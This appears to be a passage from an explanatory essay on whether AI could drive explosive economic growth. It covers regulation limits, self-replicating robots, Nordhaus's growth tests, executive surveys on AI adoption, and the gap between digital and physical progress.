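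Better experimental design is the stronger reply, because nobody now spends a thousand years of thought on a single experiment. How much it would help is hard to guess. If careful planning made experiments in chemistry and biology more efficient by the same factor of three to ten that Aschenbrenner reports for AI research, those fields might speed up several times over with their existing laboratories, but going much further would take more laboratories.

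Unlike a chemical reaction or a growing crop, regulation moves at a speed governments can change. They might approve products faster if AI could predict side effects reliably, or slow everything down because new products were arriving too quickly to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to technology advancing at its present pace while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. As long as people have to approve what AI invents, their attention limits how fast technology can advance.

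### Robots that build robots

The industrial explosion would remove many of these limits by giving AI a physical workforce. Robots could mine materials, assemble parts, build laboratories and power stations, and make more robots. Until now, a shortage of workers has eventually limited the benefit of adding machines. Once industry no longer needs human labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to keep doubling without that constraint.

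Robots are not close to this yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. The two main barriers they name are control, which better AI should improve, and cost, which mass production should reduce. Their example is solar power, where the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

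Those figures imply that the price fell by about 27% with each doubling of capacity. But the 17 or so doublings took about half a century, or roughly three years each. For robots to achieve the same fall in price within a decade, factories would have to double total production every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

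In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor is more optimistic about robots. He thinks their software can already learn roughly as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing power, while ordinary hardware engineering is the main constraint. He expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but thinks they will mostly involve things such as energy rather than human labour.

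That would be a very different world from the one in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, since companies can build power stations but can't manufacture people. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, so energy use could double many times before reaching that limit. The speed at which industry can build equipment to capture the energy would limit growth sooner. If a robot factory can copy itself in six months but a power station takes three years to build, a shortage of electricity will hold back the first wave of growth. Robots might build power stations faster than people do, but concrete would still need time to set and someone would still have to approve the site.

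### Signs in the economy so far

The early stages of an economic singularity might show up in economic statistics, and Nordhaus proposed several tests for them. One is whether people spend an ever larger share of their income on the computer industry's products as computing gets cheaper, which could raise economic growth towards that industry's rate. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012, and found that people overall tended to do the opposite, spending relatively less on what became relatively cheaper.

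An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises two other tests, both concerning production. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it had been slowing. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, rather than to workers, should approach 100%. Jones and Tonetti put that share at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would not reach 100% until about 2170. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and the forum post takes this to mean not before 2100.

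His tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the time he wrote, but much weaker evidence about what general AI would do, because he was testing for a gradual approach to an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks follow almost identical paths for the next 75 years. A forecaster could not use statistics from those years to determine which economy was going to explode.

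Surveys of companies show what AI has done more recently. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026:

| Question | Average or share |
|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 69% |
| Executive's own use | 1.5 hours a week |
| No effect on the firm's productivity in the past three years | 89% |
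| Expected effect on productivity over the next three years | +1.4% |
| Expected effect on output | +0.8% |
| Expected effect on employment | −0.7% |

American executives expected the largest gain in productivity, 2.25% over three years. That is about 0.75% a year, which would be a welcome improvement for a rich country but is far from explosive growth.

The adoption figure depends heavily on the question and who answers it. The US Census Bureau's survey found that only 18% of American businesses were using AI in December 2025. The executives' forecasts could also miss much of the effect, because their survey covers existing firms and AI may do more for companies founded to use it. Economists' forecasts differ far more. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage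 points every year.

Both sides should expect small effects so far. An hour and a half is about 4% of a working week, so an executive who worked twice as fast during that time would get only about 4% more done. In the weak-link formula, even unlimited output from a small part of the economy adds little, and most of the gain comes as the last constraints disappear. So a survey taken while people still do most of the work can't show what would happen if AI did almost all of it.

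The survey is better evidence about how quickly companies change. Most of these firms had AI but hardly used it, and a superintelligence would have to work with the same firms or replace them. It might be much easier to adopt than current systems, because it could redesign a company's procedures instead of waiting for managers to do it. But it would still need access to the company's data, equipment and customers, and someone would have to permit that.

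### Digital and physical technology

The technology premise is most plausible where AI can do the work and check it on a computer. A proof, a program or a more efficient algorithm can be useful within minutes of its discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress in drug development and high-energy physics. For example, superintelligence could greatly speed up chip design, but new chip factories could still take years to build.

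The difference also affects safety. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, because they consist mostly of software. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. So even if AI greatly sped up invention, people could still have to wait for factories and clinics to produce and deliver the most useful inventions.

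MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields needn't prevent a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress is an average. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the rest stopped, the average rate would still be ten times as fast. This holds for counting discoveries, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what people could buy or build, because most products draw on several fields at once. A new airliner needs design software, alloys, a factory and certification flights, and it can't carry passengers until the slowest of these is ready.
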